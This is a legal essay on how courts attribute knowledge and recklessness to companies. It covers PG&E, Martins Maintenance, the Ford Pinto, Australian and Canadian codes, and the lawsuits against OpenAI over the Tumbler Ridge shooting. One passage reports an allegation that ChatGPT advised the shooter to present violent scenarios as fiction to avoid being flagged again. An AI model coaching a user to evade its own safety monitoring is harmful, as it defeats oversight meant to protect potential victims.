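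The jurors had to mark on their verdict slips how they reached their verdict. They convicted four related rail companies on the employees' collective knowledge, and did not convict any of them on the basis of an individual employee's crime. This makes the case better evidence than *Bank of New England* that a jury will use the doctrine when it has the choice. The appeal judges upheld the verdicts and limited the doctrine to crimes that the legislature created, with no equivalent in the older common law, and that require mere knowledge.

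The case of Martins Maintenance, a Rhode Island cleaning company, tested those conditions on a much more serious crime. One of its janitors, Fernando Roland, forced two immigrant women to clean for little or no pay, kept their passports and threatened them. A jury convicted him of 11 counts of trafficking in December 2023, and a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, as GBH's *New Bedford man sentenced to 5 years in prison* (2023) reported.

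The company's own case had reached the Massachusetts Appeals Court the year before, in *Commonwealth v. Martins Maintenance, Inc* (2022). The judges thought the question close but held that Roland's crime did not count as the company's, because he was a low-level cleaner whom the company had given no authority to take on other workers. However, the statute also punishes anyone who knowingly profits from forced labour, and for that offence the judges were willing to combine what the rest of the staff knew.

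Company records showed that Roland had clocked in at two places at once at least 14 times and had reported impossibly long hours. His supervisors had met the women at work. One supervisor knew that a woman was working under another cleaner's name, asked about her immigration status, and told her to keep using someone else's name. Another suspected that Roland was "subbing people in and out for him" but let it go, because the vice-president only wanted the buildings clean.

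None of these facts amounts to knowing that Roland had taken anyone's passport or threatened anyone. The staff knew that he was using unofficial workers, and inferring forced labour from that is the kind of step that Mihailis Diamantis says aggregation cannot supply. The judges justified the inference partly by adding that a company's knowledge may be inferred from deliberate blindness. They also had to find only probable cause for charges, which takes far less evidence than a conviction.

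The company pleaded guilty, so no jury decided whether it knew. A judge ordered it to pay a $20,000 fine and more than $42,000 in restitution to the two women. Prosecutors had also charged it with wage offences, and Fall River Reporter's *Rhode Island and Massachusetts cleaning company sentenced over forced labor* does not specify which charges the company admitted.

### What PG&E knew about its hooks

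Pacific Gas and Electric, the California utility whose pipeline exploded in San Bruno in 2010, was on probation for that disaster when it caused a worse one, the Camp Fire. On 8 November 2018 an iron hook broke on a transmission tower in the Feather River Canyon. A live 115,000-volt line swung against the tower and showered molten metal onto dry grass. The fire reached the town of Paradise, seven miles away, in less than an hour and a half. It destroyed about 18,800 buildings, and prosecutors attributed 84 deaths directly to it.

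A special grand jury in Butte County heard nearly 100 witnesses over about a year. The district attorney published the evidence in a report, which the consumer group TURN attached to a regulatory filing, *Comments of The Utility Reform Network on the Request for Safety Certification* (2020). The hook was between 97 and 100 years old. It had worn through from rubbing against the plate it hung from whenever the wind moved the line, and the prosecutors believed the wear had been visible for at least 50 years.

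According to the prosecutors, PG&E had known about the general problem since 1987, when its laboratory examined worn hooks and plates from a line that had once been part of the same route and found grooves possibly caused by swinging in the wind. In 2011 an engineer who saw photographs of similar wear on another line recommended a new plate for that tower. In June 2018, less than five months before the fire, the laboratory estimated that plates from a third line were wearing by seven thousandths of an inch a year and would last between 97 and 100 years. The line in the Feather River Canyon had gone into service in 1921, 97 years earlier. PG&E did not circulate the laboratory's finding or order a search for old hooks.

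Outside consultants had warned PG&E in 2010 that its towers were ageing. They recommended that it climb and inspect the towers every three to five years and start testing a sample of those more than 80 years old. A senior director told investigators that the consultants' failure statistics were unreliable. The prosecutors accepted that this criticism might be fair but thought it didn't matter, because nobody disputed that the towers were old. PG&E had meanwhile made its inspections less frequent and less thorough.

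### How prosecutors tied the knowledge to the company

Of the indictment's 85 counts, 84 were for involuntary manslaughter, which in California requires criminal negligence. The company must have acted in a way that created a high risk of death or great bodily injury, and a reasonable person would have known that it did. The other count, unlawfully causing a fire, requires recklessness in much the same sense as the Model Penal Code, so the company must have been aware of the risk of fire.

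The prosecutors decided they could not charge any individual. Nobody had recorded the wear on the hook. The tower and line maintenance divisions each assumed that hooks were the other's job, and committees made most decisions. Many of the important choices dated from the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s, and it would have been almost impossible to prove that anyone in 1995 had foreseen a catastrophic fire more than 20 years later. "But the corporation as an entity," the prosecutors wrote, "is tasked with that knowledge and reckless behavior".

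The prosecutors cited no authority for that step. Life Care had defeated a similar theory in Massachusetts ten years earlier, though Massachusetts rulings do not bind California courts. The difficulty is smaller for the manslaughter counts, because criminal negligence does not depend on what anybody realised. For the fire count the prosecutors had to prove awareness, and they found it spread among laboratory staff, engineers and managers over three decades.

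PG&E pleaded guilty to every count in June 2020, so no court ruled on the theory. The company was in bankruptcy and had to complete its reorganisation plan by the end of that month to join a state insurance fund for wildfires, which gave it strong reasons to avoid a trial even if its lawyers thought the law was on their side. The plea is a rare example of a company admitting recklessness when prosecutors could not name a reckless person, but it is weak evidence that a jury or an appeal court would have accepted the theory.

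The sentence was small. California law caps the fine at $10,000 for each manslaughter count and $50,000 for the fire count, for a total of $890,000. State surcharges raised it to $3.48 million, or about $41,000 for each death. KQED reported that PG&E would pay another $500,000 towards the cost of the investigation. The judge, Michael Deems, said that a person would have faced 90 years in prison for the same crimes, according to Courthouse News (2020). The prosecutors thought that ordering the company to compensate victims would have achieved little, because its bankruptcy could wipe out the order. A convicted person usually cannot escape restitution through bankruptcy.

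### The pine tree in Shasta County

A later case suggests how the theory might have done in court. In September 2020 a pine fell on a PG&E line in Shasta County and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. Prosecutors again charged the company with manslaughter. PG&E's lawyers argued that leaving the tree standing was a mistake, not a crime (ABC10, *Judge dismisses PG&E's manslaughter charges in Zogg Fire*). In a tentative ruling in April 2023, Judge Daniel Flynn agreed that the company had not been reckless. He wrote that PG&E "was not actually aware of the danger the offending tree posed", so it could not have disregarded that danger (Courthouse News).

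The district attorney then accepted a $50 million settlement, and the judge dismissed the charges. The company admitted no wrongdoing and paid about 12 times what the Camp Fire sentence had cost it.

Taken literally, Flynn's reasoning would have helped PG&E over the Camp Fire too, since nobody had identified the broken hook as dangerous either. But the cases differ in what the company knew about the kind of danger. In the pine case, inspectors had repeatedly patrolled the area, and Flynn saw no evidence that they had fallen below the proper standard. Before the Camp Fire, PG&E's laboratory had measured how fast old metal wore out, yet nobody went to look at the oldest hooks. A man who fires into a crowd is reckless even if he doesn't know whom he will hit, and by the same logic a company can know that its old hardware will start a fire without knowing which tower will fail. Somebody must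 still have had that thought, though, so the question remains whose awareness counts.

### Australia: proving fault through corporate culture

Part 2.5 of Australia's *Criminal Code* was designed to answer that question without always pointing to a person. It has applied to federal crimes generally since December 2001. An employee's act within the scope of the job counts as the company's act. Intention, knowledge or recklessness counts as the company's if the company "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence, and prosecutors can prove this in several ways, including by showing that:

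- the board intentionally, knowingly or recklessly engaged in the conduct, or authorised or permitted the offence;
- a high managerial agent did so, unless the company proves that it took due care to prevent it;
- a corporate culture existed that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach;
- the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required people to obey the law in question.

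A high managerial agent is someone senior enough that their conduct can be taken to represent company policy, much as in the Model Penal Code. Corporate culture means "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company as a whole or in the part where the offence happened. A court can consider whether a high managerial agent had approved similar offences before, and whether the employee reasonably expected such an agent to approve this one.

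The *Code* has a separate rule for negligence. A court can add together the conduct of any number of employees and find the company negligent as a whole, even if no single employee was. Evidence of negligence includes poor supervision and a lack of adequate systems for passing information to the people who need it. Life Care's deleted order closely matches that description, though a death in an Australian nursing home would normally fall under state law, to which Part 2.5 does not apply.

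That limit is one reason prosecutors have seldom used the rules on culture. When the Australian Law Reform Commission reviewed them in 2020, nearly two decades after they took effect, it found very little case law. Parliament had also replaced Part 2.5 in some of the busiest areas of corporate crime, including competition and much of financial services, with rules that make it easier to attribute an employee's state of mind to the company. Prosecutors also do not need to prove a culture where a senior manager is plainly guilty. To make it easier to convict companies of bribing foreign officials, Parliament created an offence of failing to prevent bribery, which took effect in September 2024.

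### Canada: adding up conduct, then judging the senior officers

Canada changed its law because of an explosion of methane and coal dust that killed 26 miners at the Westray mine in Nova Scotia in May 1992. Prosecutions of the company and two managers collapsed. The new rules took effect in March 2004 and treat negligence and deliberate crime differently.

Section 22.1 of Canada's *Criminal Code* sets out how a company can be guilty of a crime of negligence. Prosecutors must first show that one of the company's representatives committed the offence, or that several representatives acted in ways that would have made one person guilty if that person had done it all. Representatives include employees, agents and contractors. Prosecutors must then show that the senior officer responsible for that side of the business, or the senior officers collectively, fell markedly below the care that could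 reasonably be expected to prevent the offence. A senior officer is anyone who plays an important part in setting policy or manages an important aspect of the company's activities.

Section 22.2 covers crimes that require fault other than negligence, including awareness of a risk. It does not let prosecutors combine the fault of several people. The company is guilty only if a senior officer, intending at least partly to benefit it, commits the offence, directs others to do the prohibited act while having the required state of mind, or knows that a representative is committing or about to commit an offence and fails to take all reasonable measures to stop it.

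The definition of criminal negligence blurs this division. The offence requires "wanton or reckless disregard" for other people's lives or safety, but Canadian courts test for it by asking whether the conduct was a marked and substantial departure from what a reasonable person would do. They therefore apply section 22.1. A jury can find that a company showed reckless disregard for life by combining the conduct of people who never saw the danger, as long as its senior officers were also badly at fault.

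Life Care might have lost under this rule. Prosecutors could have treated the deletion, the missed checks and the substitute's failure to look as if one nurse had done all three. They would then have had to show that the director of nursing, or whoever was responsible for the checks, had let them lapse in a way that no reasonable manager would. The case would have centred on the checks skipped in March and April.

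Few companies have been convicted over deaths at work, probably not many more than a dozen in two decades, and several of them pleaded guilty. The first was Transpavé, a Quebec maker of concrete blocks, which a court fined $100,000 in 2008 over the death of a young worker. In December 2009 a suspended platform in Toronto collapsed with six men on it, killing four, including the site supervisor. Their employer, Metron Construction, pleaded guilty to criminal negligence causing death through the supervisor, and accepted that he was a senior officer. An appeal court raised its fine from $200,000 to $750,000. The case shows that a site supervisor can count as a senior officer, but it did not test the rule on adding up different people's conduct, because the supervisor was guilty of everything himself.

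Section 22.2 also has few reported cases. In 2013 a Quebec judge convicted the petrol retailer Pétroles Global of price-fixing under it.

### Does corporate culture work as proof?

The Camp Fire evidence suggests that prosecutors can prove a company's culture with ordinary evidence that jurors can read, such as budgets, inspection schedules and instructions to staff. The Butte County prosecutors cited PG&E's "corporate culture of elevating profits over safety" as a reason for the maximum fine, and they had documents to support it. In 2014, for example, a scoring system for spending gave a lower safety score to replacing temporary poles that were not expected to survive the winter than to an unnecessary project whose purpose was to move costs from one budget to another.

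A harder problem is deciding what the culture tolerated. California requires utilities to inspect their lines frequently and thoroughly, and a jury could easily find that PG&E tolerated breaches of that rule. It would be much harder to find that PG&E tolerated killing people. The Australian test is about breaches of the specific law charged, so it works well for regulatory duties and poorly for crimes such as homicide, which no company has a practice of committing.

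Martins Maintenance is closer to the kind of case the test was made for. Managers told the supervisor to do whatever got the job done and sent workers without legal status to a particular subcontractor. The supervisor let Roland's arrangements continue because he knew what the vice-president wanted, which resembles the reasonable expectation of approval that an Australian court may consider. The culture clearly tolerated unofficial workers, but prosecutors would still have had to connect that culture to forced labour.

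The last Australian route, failing to maintain a culture of obedience to the law, has a deeper flaw, because a company can fail in that way without anyone thinking about the law. Treating this failure as proof that the company intended or knowingly risked an offence turns carelessness into a far more serious kind of fault. The Massachusetts judges refused to do that. The third route is easier to defend, because people can hardly encourage or tolerate something they don't know is happening.

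Culture is also weak evidence about a single decision. An AI company might test its products carefully, encourage staff to report danger, and then, after a long and well-documented debate, release one model that it should have held back. Its culture would be good evidence for the defence, and prosecutors would have to base their case on the board or senior manager who made the decision. They would have a stronger case on culture if the company had also released earlier models despite several warnings.

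## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting: staff who urged a warning, and leaders said to have refused

The real case closest to the example company's so far is also a dispute about a single decision. In June 2025 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, closed a user's account because of violent content and did not tell the police. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Survivors and bereaved families say that OpenAI's investigators urged a warning and that its leaders overruled them. The proposed warning was about one dangerous customer, not a flaw in a model, but a court would still have to decide whose knowledge and whose decision count as OpenAI's.

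### What both sides accept

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026. According to the letter, an automated system detected Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer her. Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting people who return after a ban, but it discovered this account only after her name became public.

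On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the town's secondary school, where she killed five pupils and an educational assistant before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that another 27 people were wounded.

In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the town he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Energeticcity.ca's *Tumbler Ridge, B.C., families sue Altman and OpenAI over shooting* (2026). O'Leary had already written that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user who plans violence may not mention the target, the means and the timing. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account to the police under the new criteria.

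These statements help the plaintiffs less than they seem to, because OpenAI's staff could have made the original decision in good faith even though the company would now decide differently. American federal courts also generally bar plaintiffs from using improvements made after an injury as proof of fault, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. The timing of the change could matter more. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts "several months ago" to refine the criteria, which would mean the work began before the shooting. If the looser criteria were also in force before the shooting, the plaintiffs could ask why nobody applied them to accounts that OpenAI had already closed.

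### What the plaintiffs allege

Seven injured victims and bereaved relatives sued OpenAI and Altman in California on 29 April 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reported that in one of these suits, lawyers for a badly injured 12-year-old girl allege that the automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" and that a safety team urged managers to notify the authorities. The plaintiffs say OpenAI consciously decided not to, knowing that proper safety measures would reduce ChatGPT's market share. They also accuse it of aiding and abetting the shooting. They argue that closing the account achieved little because OpenAI gave banned users clear instructions for opening another.

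On 2 September students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints, with more detail about who made the decision. According to WXXI News' *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, they allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team thought the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team overruled it. The global affairs team handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist. One teacher alleges that the decision was made by Lehane "or by someone in his chain of command", and that Altman ratified it. She makes these claims "on information and belief", which means she believes them but cannot yet prove them at first hand.

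The plaintiffs also allege a motive. *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes their claim that the risk of deaths "never factored into the calculation", or that OpenAI treated it as "an acceptable cost of protecting the corporate brand". Plaintiffs may plead both at this stage, but only the second would be recklessness, so they would need to prove it to have OpenAI punished for conscious disregard.

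British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September. Earlier that month, Premier David Eby had said that OpenAI walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province says that "one telephone call to the RCMP" could have prevented the shooting, according to Owen's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (2026). It accuses OpenAI of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, and wants the company to pay for a new school, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

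### What OpenAI denies

OpenAI denies that the account met its standard for a referral at the time. O'Leary wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that reached its threshold. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, disputed the plaintiffs' claim about who made the decision. He told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved or that the investigators report to Lehane. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon, who said that politics and public relations played no part. His denial does not identify who made the decision.

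The dispute about the threshold may be narrower than it looks, because investigators could have thought a threat credible but not imminent and still recommended a call, which the threshold then ruled out. The plaintiffs' law firm, quoted by MobileSyrup, says the team saw "a credible threat of imminent gun violence", which would have met OpenAI's test. But the passages WXXI News quotes from the complaints do not include the word "imminent". If the investigators put their recommendation in writing, that document will matter more than either side's later statements.

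The two sides also disagree about what the conversations revealed. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*, the magazine Mother Jones reported in the autumn that OpenAI banned the first account over talk of attacking a famous shopping mall. On the second account, ChatGPT reportedly advised Van Rootselaar to present violent scenarios as fiction so that the system would not flag her again. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI answers that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that she averaged about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 but only about three a day from November.

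The drop in use could help OpenAI argue that ChatGPT did not drive her to the attack, but it is irrelevant to whether someone should have called the police in June. The lack of any mention of the school is also a limited defense against a charge of recklessness, because a person who ignores a credible threat to shoot strangers in a mall has still accepted a danger to strangers.

### Where the lawsuits stand

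There are now 41 lawsuits, all before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in the federal court for the Northern District of California. In September OpenAI asked her to dismiss them so that courts in British Columbia could hear them. It argued that the shooting raised questions about Canadian policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). Judging by that argument, OpenAI may also contest causation by pointing to others who could have stopped Van Rootselaar.

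*British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) reports that the province replied in November that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States. The plaintiffs also have a financial reason to keep the cases there. Their lawyers say that the largest punitive award in Canadian history was $1.5 million, and that the estates of the murdered children could not sue OpenAI for damages in British Columbia at all. Even if Corley keeps the cases, she may have to decide whether Californian or Canadian law governs the damages.

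On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all the suits on legal grounds. They argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books and video games, and that they had no duty to warn the police, as McIntyre reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026). They also say that ChatGPT is an online service and not a tangible product, which would defeat the defective design claims. The free speech argument seems better suited to the claims about what ChatGPT wrote than to the claim that people at OpenAI failed to warn the police.

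The argument about duty is more dangerous for the plaintiffs, because American law does not generally require anyone to protect strangers from other people's crimes. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on an exception for psychotherapists that the California Supreme Court recognised in *Tarasoff* (1976). A patient had told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The therapist asked campus police to detain him, but they soon let him go, and the therapist's superior ordered no further attempts to hold him. Nobody warned the woman, and the patient killed her. The court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

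Stacey argues that ChatGPT acted as a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It could add that a California statute now limits a therapist's duty to warn to threats against reasonably identifiable victims. Such a threat would be hard to show if her messages never mentioned the school. If Corley decides that OpenAI owed no duty, the claims over its failure to warn will fail, whether or not its leaders overruled staff.

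So far she has ruled on secrecy but not on any of this. On 3 December she refused OpenAI's request to seal the chat logs as a whole and allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The court is due to unseal the documents on 8 December and, on 17 December, to hear OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia. The logs should show what the reviewers could read, but the plaintiffs will need the internal records to learn who decided what to do about it.

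### Who counts as the company in a California civil court

The plaintiffs can win ordinary damages without proving that an executive was at fault. They also want punitive damages, which section 3294 of California's Civil Code allows only for malice, oppression or fraud.

Conscious disregard for other people's safety counts as malice only if the conduct is also "despicable". For conscious disregard, California courts generally require that the defendant knew of the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them. "Probable" sounds more demanding than the Model Penal Code's "substantial" risk, and the Code does not require despicable conduct.

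Section 3294(b) is the attribution rule. A company pays punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, a director or a managing agent:

- was personally guilty of malice, oppression or fraud;
- authorised or ratified the employee's wrongful conduct; or
- knew in advance that the employee was unfit, and employed him or her in conscious disregard of others.

In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court explained who counts as a managing agent. A zone manager in charge of eight Ultramar convenience stores and at least 65 employees fired a worker named White for testifying at a former colleague's unemployment benefits hearing. Ultramar argued that the manager was too junior for her conduct to justify punitive damages. The court held that managing agents are employees who exercise substantial independent authority and judgement, so that their decisions ultimately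 determine corporate policy. The power to hire and fire is not enough. The zone manager qualified because her superiors had left most of the running of the stores to her.

Ten years later the court made the test stricter in a case against McKesson, a drug distributor. It said "corporate policy" meant formal policies that affect a substantial part of the company and are likely to come to its leaders' attention, so a McKesson supervisor with four subordinates did not qualify.

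Managing agents are a much larger group than the people who count as a company's directing mind under English law, but a far smaller group than the employees who can make a company guilty under respondeat superior. An investigator who reads flagged conversations would probably not be a managing agent.

### How Ford's crash tests became Ford's malice

*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), an appeal over the Ford Pinto, shows how such a rule works when the people who discovered the danger had no power to remove it. In May 1972 a new Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The fuel tank ruptured and the Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her injuries, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns.

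Ford had put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only nine or ten inches of space to absorb a crash, where exposed bolts on the axle housing could puncture it. In Ford's own tests, tanks failed at about 21 miles an hour. The court accepted evidence that changes costing $15.30 a car would have protected the tank in rear collisions at 34 to 38 miles an hour.

Ford's crash testers were in much the same position as the example company's researchers. Their knowledge alone would not have supported punitive damages, so the plaintiffs had to prove that it had reached the people who approved the car. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run crash testing, testified that top management knew about the danger and the cheap remedies but went ahead to save money. Other witnesses confirmed that the results went up the chain of command. Harold MacDonald, a vice-president, attended a product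 review meeting where a report on the tests was considered and any correction was postponed. Another vice-president, Robert Alexander, had told Copp that he knew the results.

The appeal court held that both men could make decisions that ultimately determined corporate policy, the test that *White* later applied. Ford also argued that two engineers who knew about the defect should not count, because they had told Copp they were powerless to change the design. The judges thought this made no difference, because the engineers had either asked managers for a redesign or kept quiet knowing what the answer would be. In both cases, people with managerial authority had decided against a correction.

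The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld that amount. The trial had ended before section 3294(b) took effect, so the court applied an older rule about employees in a "managerial capacity". Its reasoning also fits the current rule.

Ford did better in the Indiana prosecution for reckless homicide, where a jury acquitted it in March 1980. In August 1978 a van had hit a 1973 Pinto from behind, and the fire killed three teenage girls. The state's reckless homicide law was too new to cover the car's design, so prosecutors had to show that Ford had recklessly failed to repair the car or warn its owners in the 41 days before the crash. Ford had announced a recall two months before the crash. The judge excluded most of the internal documents because they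 were about earlier models, and the defence argued that the van had been going so fast that other small cars would have fared no better. If convicted, Ford would have faced at most $30,000 in fines.

The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The California jury judged managers who had read the test results and approved the design anyway, whereas the Indiana jury judged the company's conduct during six weeks when a recall was already under way. The standard of proof also differed. The Indiana jurors saw few of the staff warnings, so the acquittal is weak evidence that such warnings can't make a company reckless.

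### Applying the rule to OpenAI

Attribution is fairly easy on the plaintiffs' account. Altman is an officer. Lehane probably is too, but even if his title does not make him one, a person who approves decisions about when to call the police is very likely a managing agent. If somebody lower in Lehane's department made the decision, the plaintiffs would need to prove that Altman ratified it, which California courts say requires actual knowledge of the conduct and its outrageous nature. His signature on a list of closed accounts would not be enough, and neither would his apology, because it expressed regret for the decision.

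OpenAI's account places the decision in Kwon's department instead of Lehane's. But Kwon, as chief strategy officer, is presumably also senior enough to count under section 3294(b), so the plaintiffs could still satisfy that section if Kwon made or approved the decision.

Who made the decision matters more to the question of malice. A jury might well find it despicable if a head of public relations silenced investigators to avoid bad publicity. It would be less likely to think so if a lawyer weighed a user's privacy against an uncertain threat and honestly concluded that the evidence fell short. So Kwon's denial that public relations played any part helps OpenAI more than his explanation of who reports to whom.

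It is also possible that nobody senior heard about Van Rootselaar before the shooting, and that a reviewer or lawyer applied the threshold for reporting threats of violence. The plaintiffs' best target would then be the threshold itself, since it is a formal policy for the whole service and somebody with authority must have approved it. They could make the same argument about the instructions for opening a new account after a ban.

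Challenging the policy could even make awareness easier to prove. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI closed 1,000 accounts a year for similar conversations, and that each of those users had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going on to kill. An executive considering any one account would see a very small risk. An executive who adopted a rule against reporting any of them would be accepting a chance of about 63 per cent that at least one would kill within the year. OpenAI could answer that the alternative was to send the police after 999 people who would never have hurt anyone, which is a serious drawback. But if trained investigators had singled out Van Rootselaar as a credible threat, an executive who knew that would have known she posed a larger risk than the average user in this group.

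The plaintiffs cannot simply combine the investigators' belief with an executive's decision. In *Romo v. Ford Motor Co.* (2002), a case about a Ford Bronco rollover, a California appeal court allowed a jury to combine the knowledge and acts of several managing agents, because it saw almost no other way to prove malice in a large company. The U.S. Supreme Court later vacated that judgment so that the state court could reconsider the size of the award. Even under *Romo*, though, the knowledge has to belong to managing agents. In *Grimshaw*, two vice-presidents had the test results. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs will need a message, a meeting or a witness showing that the investigators' view reached someone equally senior.

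General fears about AI don't prove that a company's leaders knew about a specific threat. Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, argued that the heads of AI companies know their technology is risky, because some of them have called for a global slowdown in its development. But an executive can believe that AI might one day cause a catastrophe without knowing that a particular teenager is planning a shooting.

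### Florida's investigation and proposal

The Tumbler Ridge suits are civil. Canadian police are still investigating the shooting, and Canada's rules on senior officers would govern any criminal case against a company. Florida has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over an earlier attack. Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner of killing two people and wounding several others at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. According to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, in the hours and minutes before the attack he asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters, and how many victims it takes to attract media attention.

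Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation in April 2026 and made it a criminal one two weeks later, according to CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. His office has since added to it the murders of two University of South Florida doctoral students, whose suspected killer also used ChatGPT. OpenAI has said of the Florida State shooting that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime", as Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reported. Florida had apparently brought no criminal charges against the company by early December.

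Uthmeier says he wants to know how the company's executives designed the chatbot and how much they knew about the crimes. The answer could decide which charges are possible. Florida convicts someone of helping with another person's crime only if the helper consciously intended the crime to happen, and it is hard to imagine that an OpenAI executive did. Manslaughter by culpable negligence would fit the facts more easily, because a jury can convict a defendant who should have known that the conduct was likely to cause death or serious injury. Prosecutors would still have to identify the conduct. Uthmeier complains that Ikner's questions should have triggered an alert to the police and did not, which is different from an executive overruling staff who wanted to send one.

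Florida also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, alleging, among other things, that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety mechanisms. According to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, he quoted Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, who had written that he did not think OpenAI was "currently on track" to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

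This warning is much closer to the one in the example than anything in the shooting cases, because it comes from somebody with a formal role in governing OpenAI and concerns the company's own systems. If the feared harm happened, a plaintiff would use it to show that people near the top of OpenAI knew of the danger. But Christiano was warning against the risk, not accepting it, so the plaintiff would also have to show who received the warning and went ahead.

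In September Uthmeier also proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products help people commit crimes. As he described it, the law would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes such a product, and would target those with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment and safety settings. Courts could impose heavy fines, order payments to victims, appoint a monitor or suspend the company's business in the state. WLRN reported that nobody had drafted the bill. Lawmakers cannot consider it before their regular session begins in March 2027 unless the governor or legislature calls a special session. The law could not apply to the Florida State shooting, because the U.S. Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

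The proposal, as Uthmeier outlined it, would attribute a crime to a company because the company controlled the product, whatever its employees knew. Prosecutors would not need to find a guilty executive, but a company that had taken every reasonable precaution could be convicted unless the bill included a defence or required some fault. The moral objection to convicting a blameless company would be stronger here than it is to respondeat superior, which at least requires a guilty employee.

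One good argument for Uthmeier's approach, which bases liability on control, is that it would remove the legal advantage a company gains by not reviewing flagged accounts. OpenAI is more legally exposed over Tumbler Ridge because its staff read the conversations and, according to the plaintiffs, recognised the threat. A company that never reviewed flagged accounts would have no record of its leaders overruling investigators. But a duty to review serious threats would also remove that advantage, without making the company guilty of whatever its users did.

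## The same AI company under each rule

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs still have to find out who at OpenAI knew what, but the example company's facts are fixed. Its researchers forecast a 2 per cent chance of a hospital failure that would kill about 1,000 people, the company released the model, and the failure happened. The versions of the example differ in who knew of the danger before the release. In Version C, the forecast existed only in pieces.

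Suppose that the company skipped three months of testing only to beat a competitor, so that a jury would think the risk unjustified. Suppose too that courts in both countries can hear the case, and that the company owed the hospitals' patients a duty of care. The forecast would help to establish that duty, because it proves the company could foresee harm to patients. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) makes a similar point about American civil law, where warnings from AI experts and companies tend to make misuse of AI foreseeable.

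The rules also belong to different kinds of case. For the identification doctrine and section 250, the natural charge is public nuisance, which covers recklessly creating a risk of serious harm to the public. For respondeat superior and collective knowledge, it is reckless homicide under the law of an American state. The 2007 Act has its own offence, and California's managing-agent rule decides only whether victims can win punitive damages. On those assumptions, the results are:

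| | Version A: chief executive read the report | Version B: head of safety cut the warning | Version C: three teams each held a piece | Version D: leaders avoided such reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw the danger | Researchers and chief executive | Researchers and head of safety | Nobody | Researchers; leaders may have suspected it |
| Who approved the release | Chief executive | Chief executive | Leaders | Leaders |
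| Identification doctrine | Reckless, if the chief executive had the final say | Nothing | Nothing | Reckless, if leaders with the final say suspected a deadly risk |
| 2007 Act | Gross breach likely | Gross breach possible | Gross breach possible | Gross breach likely |
| Section 250 | Reckless | Reckless, if the head of safety is a senior manager and was reckless herself | Nothing | Reckless, if a senior manager who approved the release suspected a deadly risk |
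| Respondeat superior | Reckless, if 2 per cent is a substantial risk | Reckless, if the head of safety was | Nothing | Reckless, if anyone who approved the release suspected a deadly risk |
| Collective knowledge | Adds nothing | Company knows of the forecast, but that does not make it reckless | Company knows three facts, but that does not make it reckless | Company knows of the forecast, but that does not make it reckless |
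| California's managing-agent rule | Punitive damages possible | Punitive damages possible | No punitive damages | Punitive damages possible |

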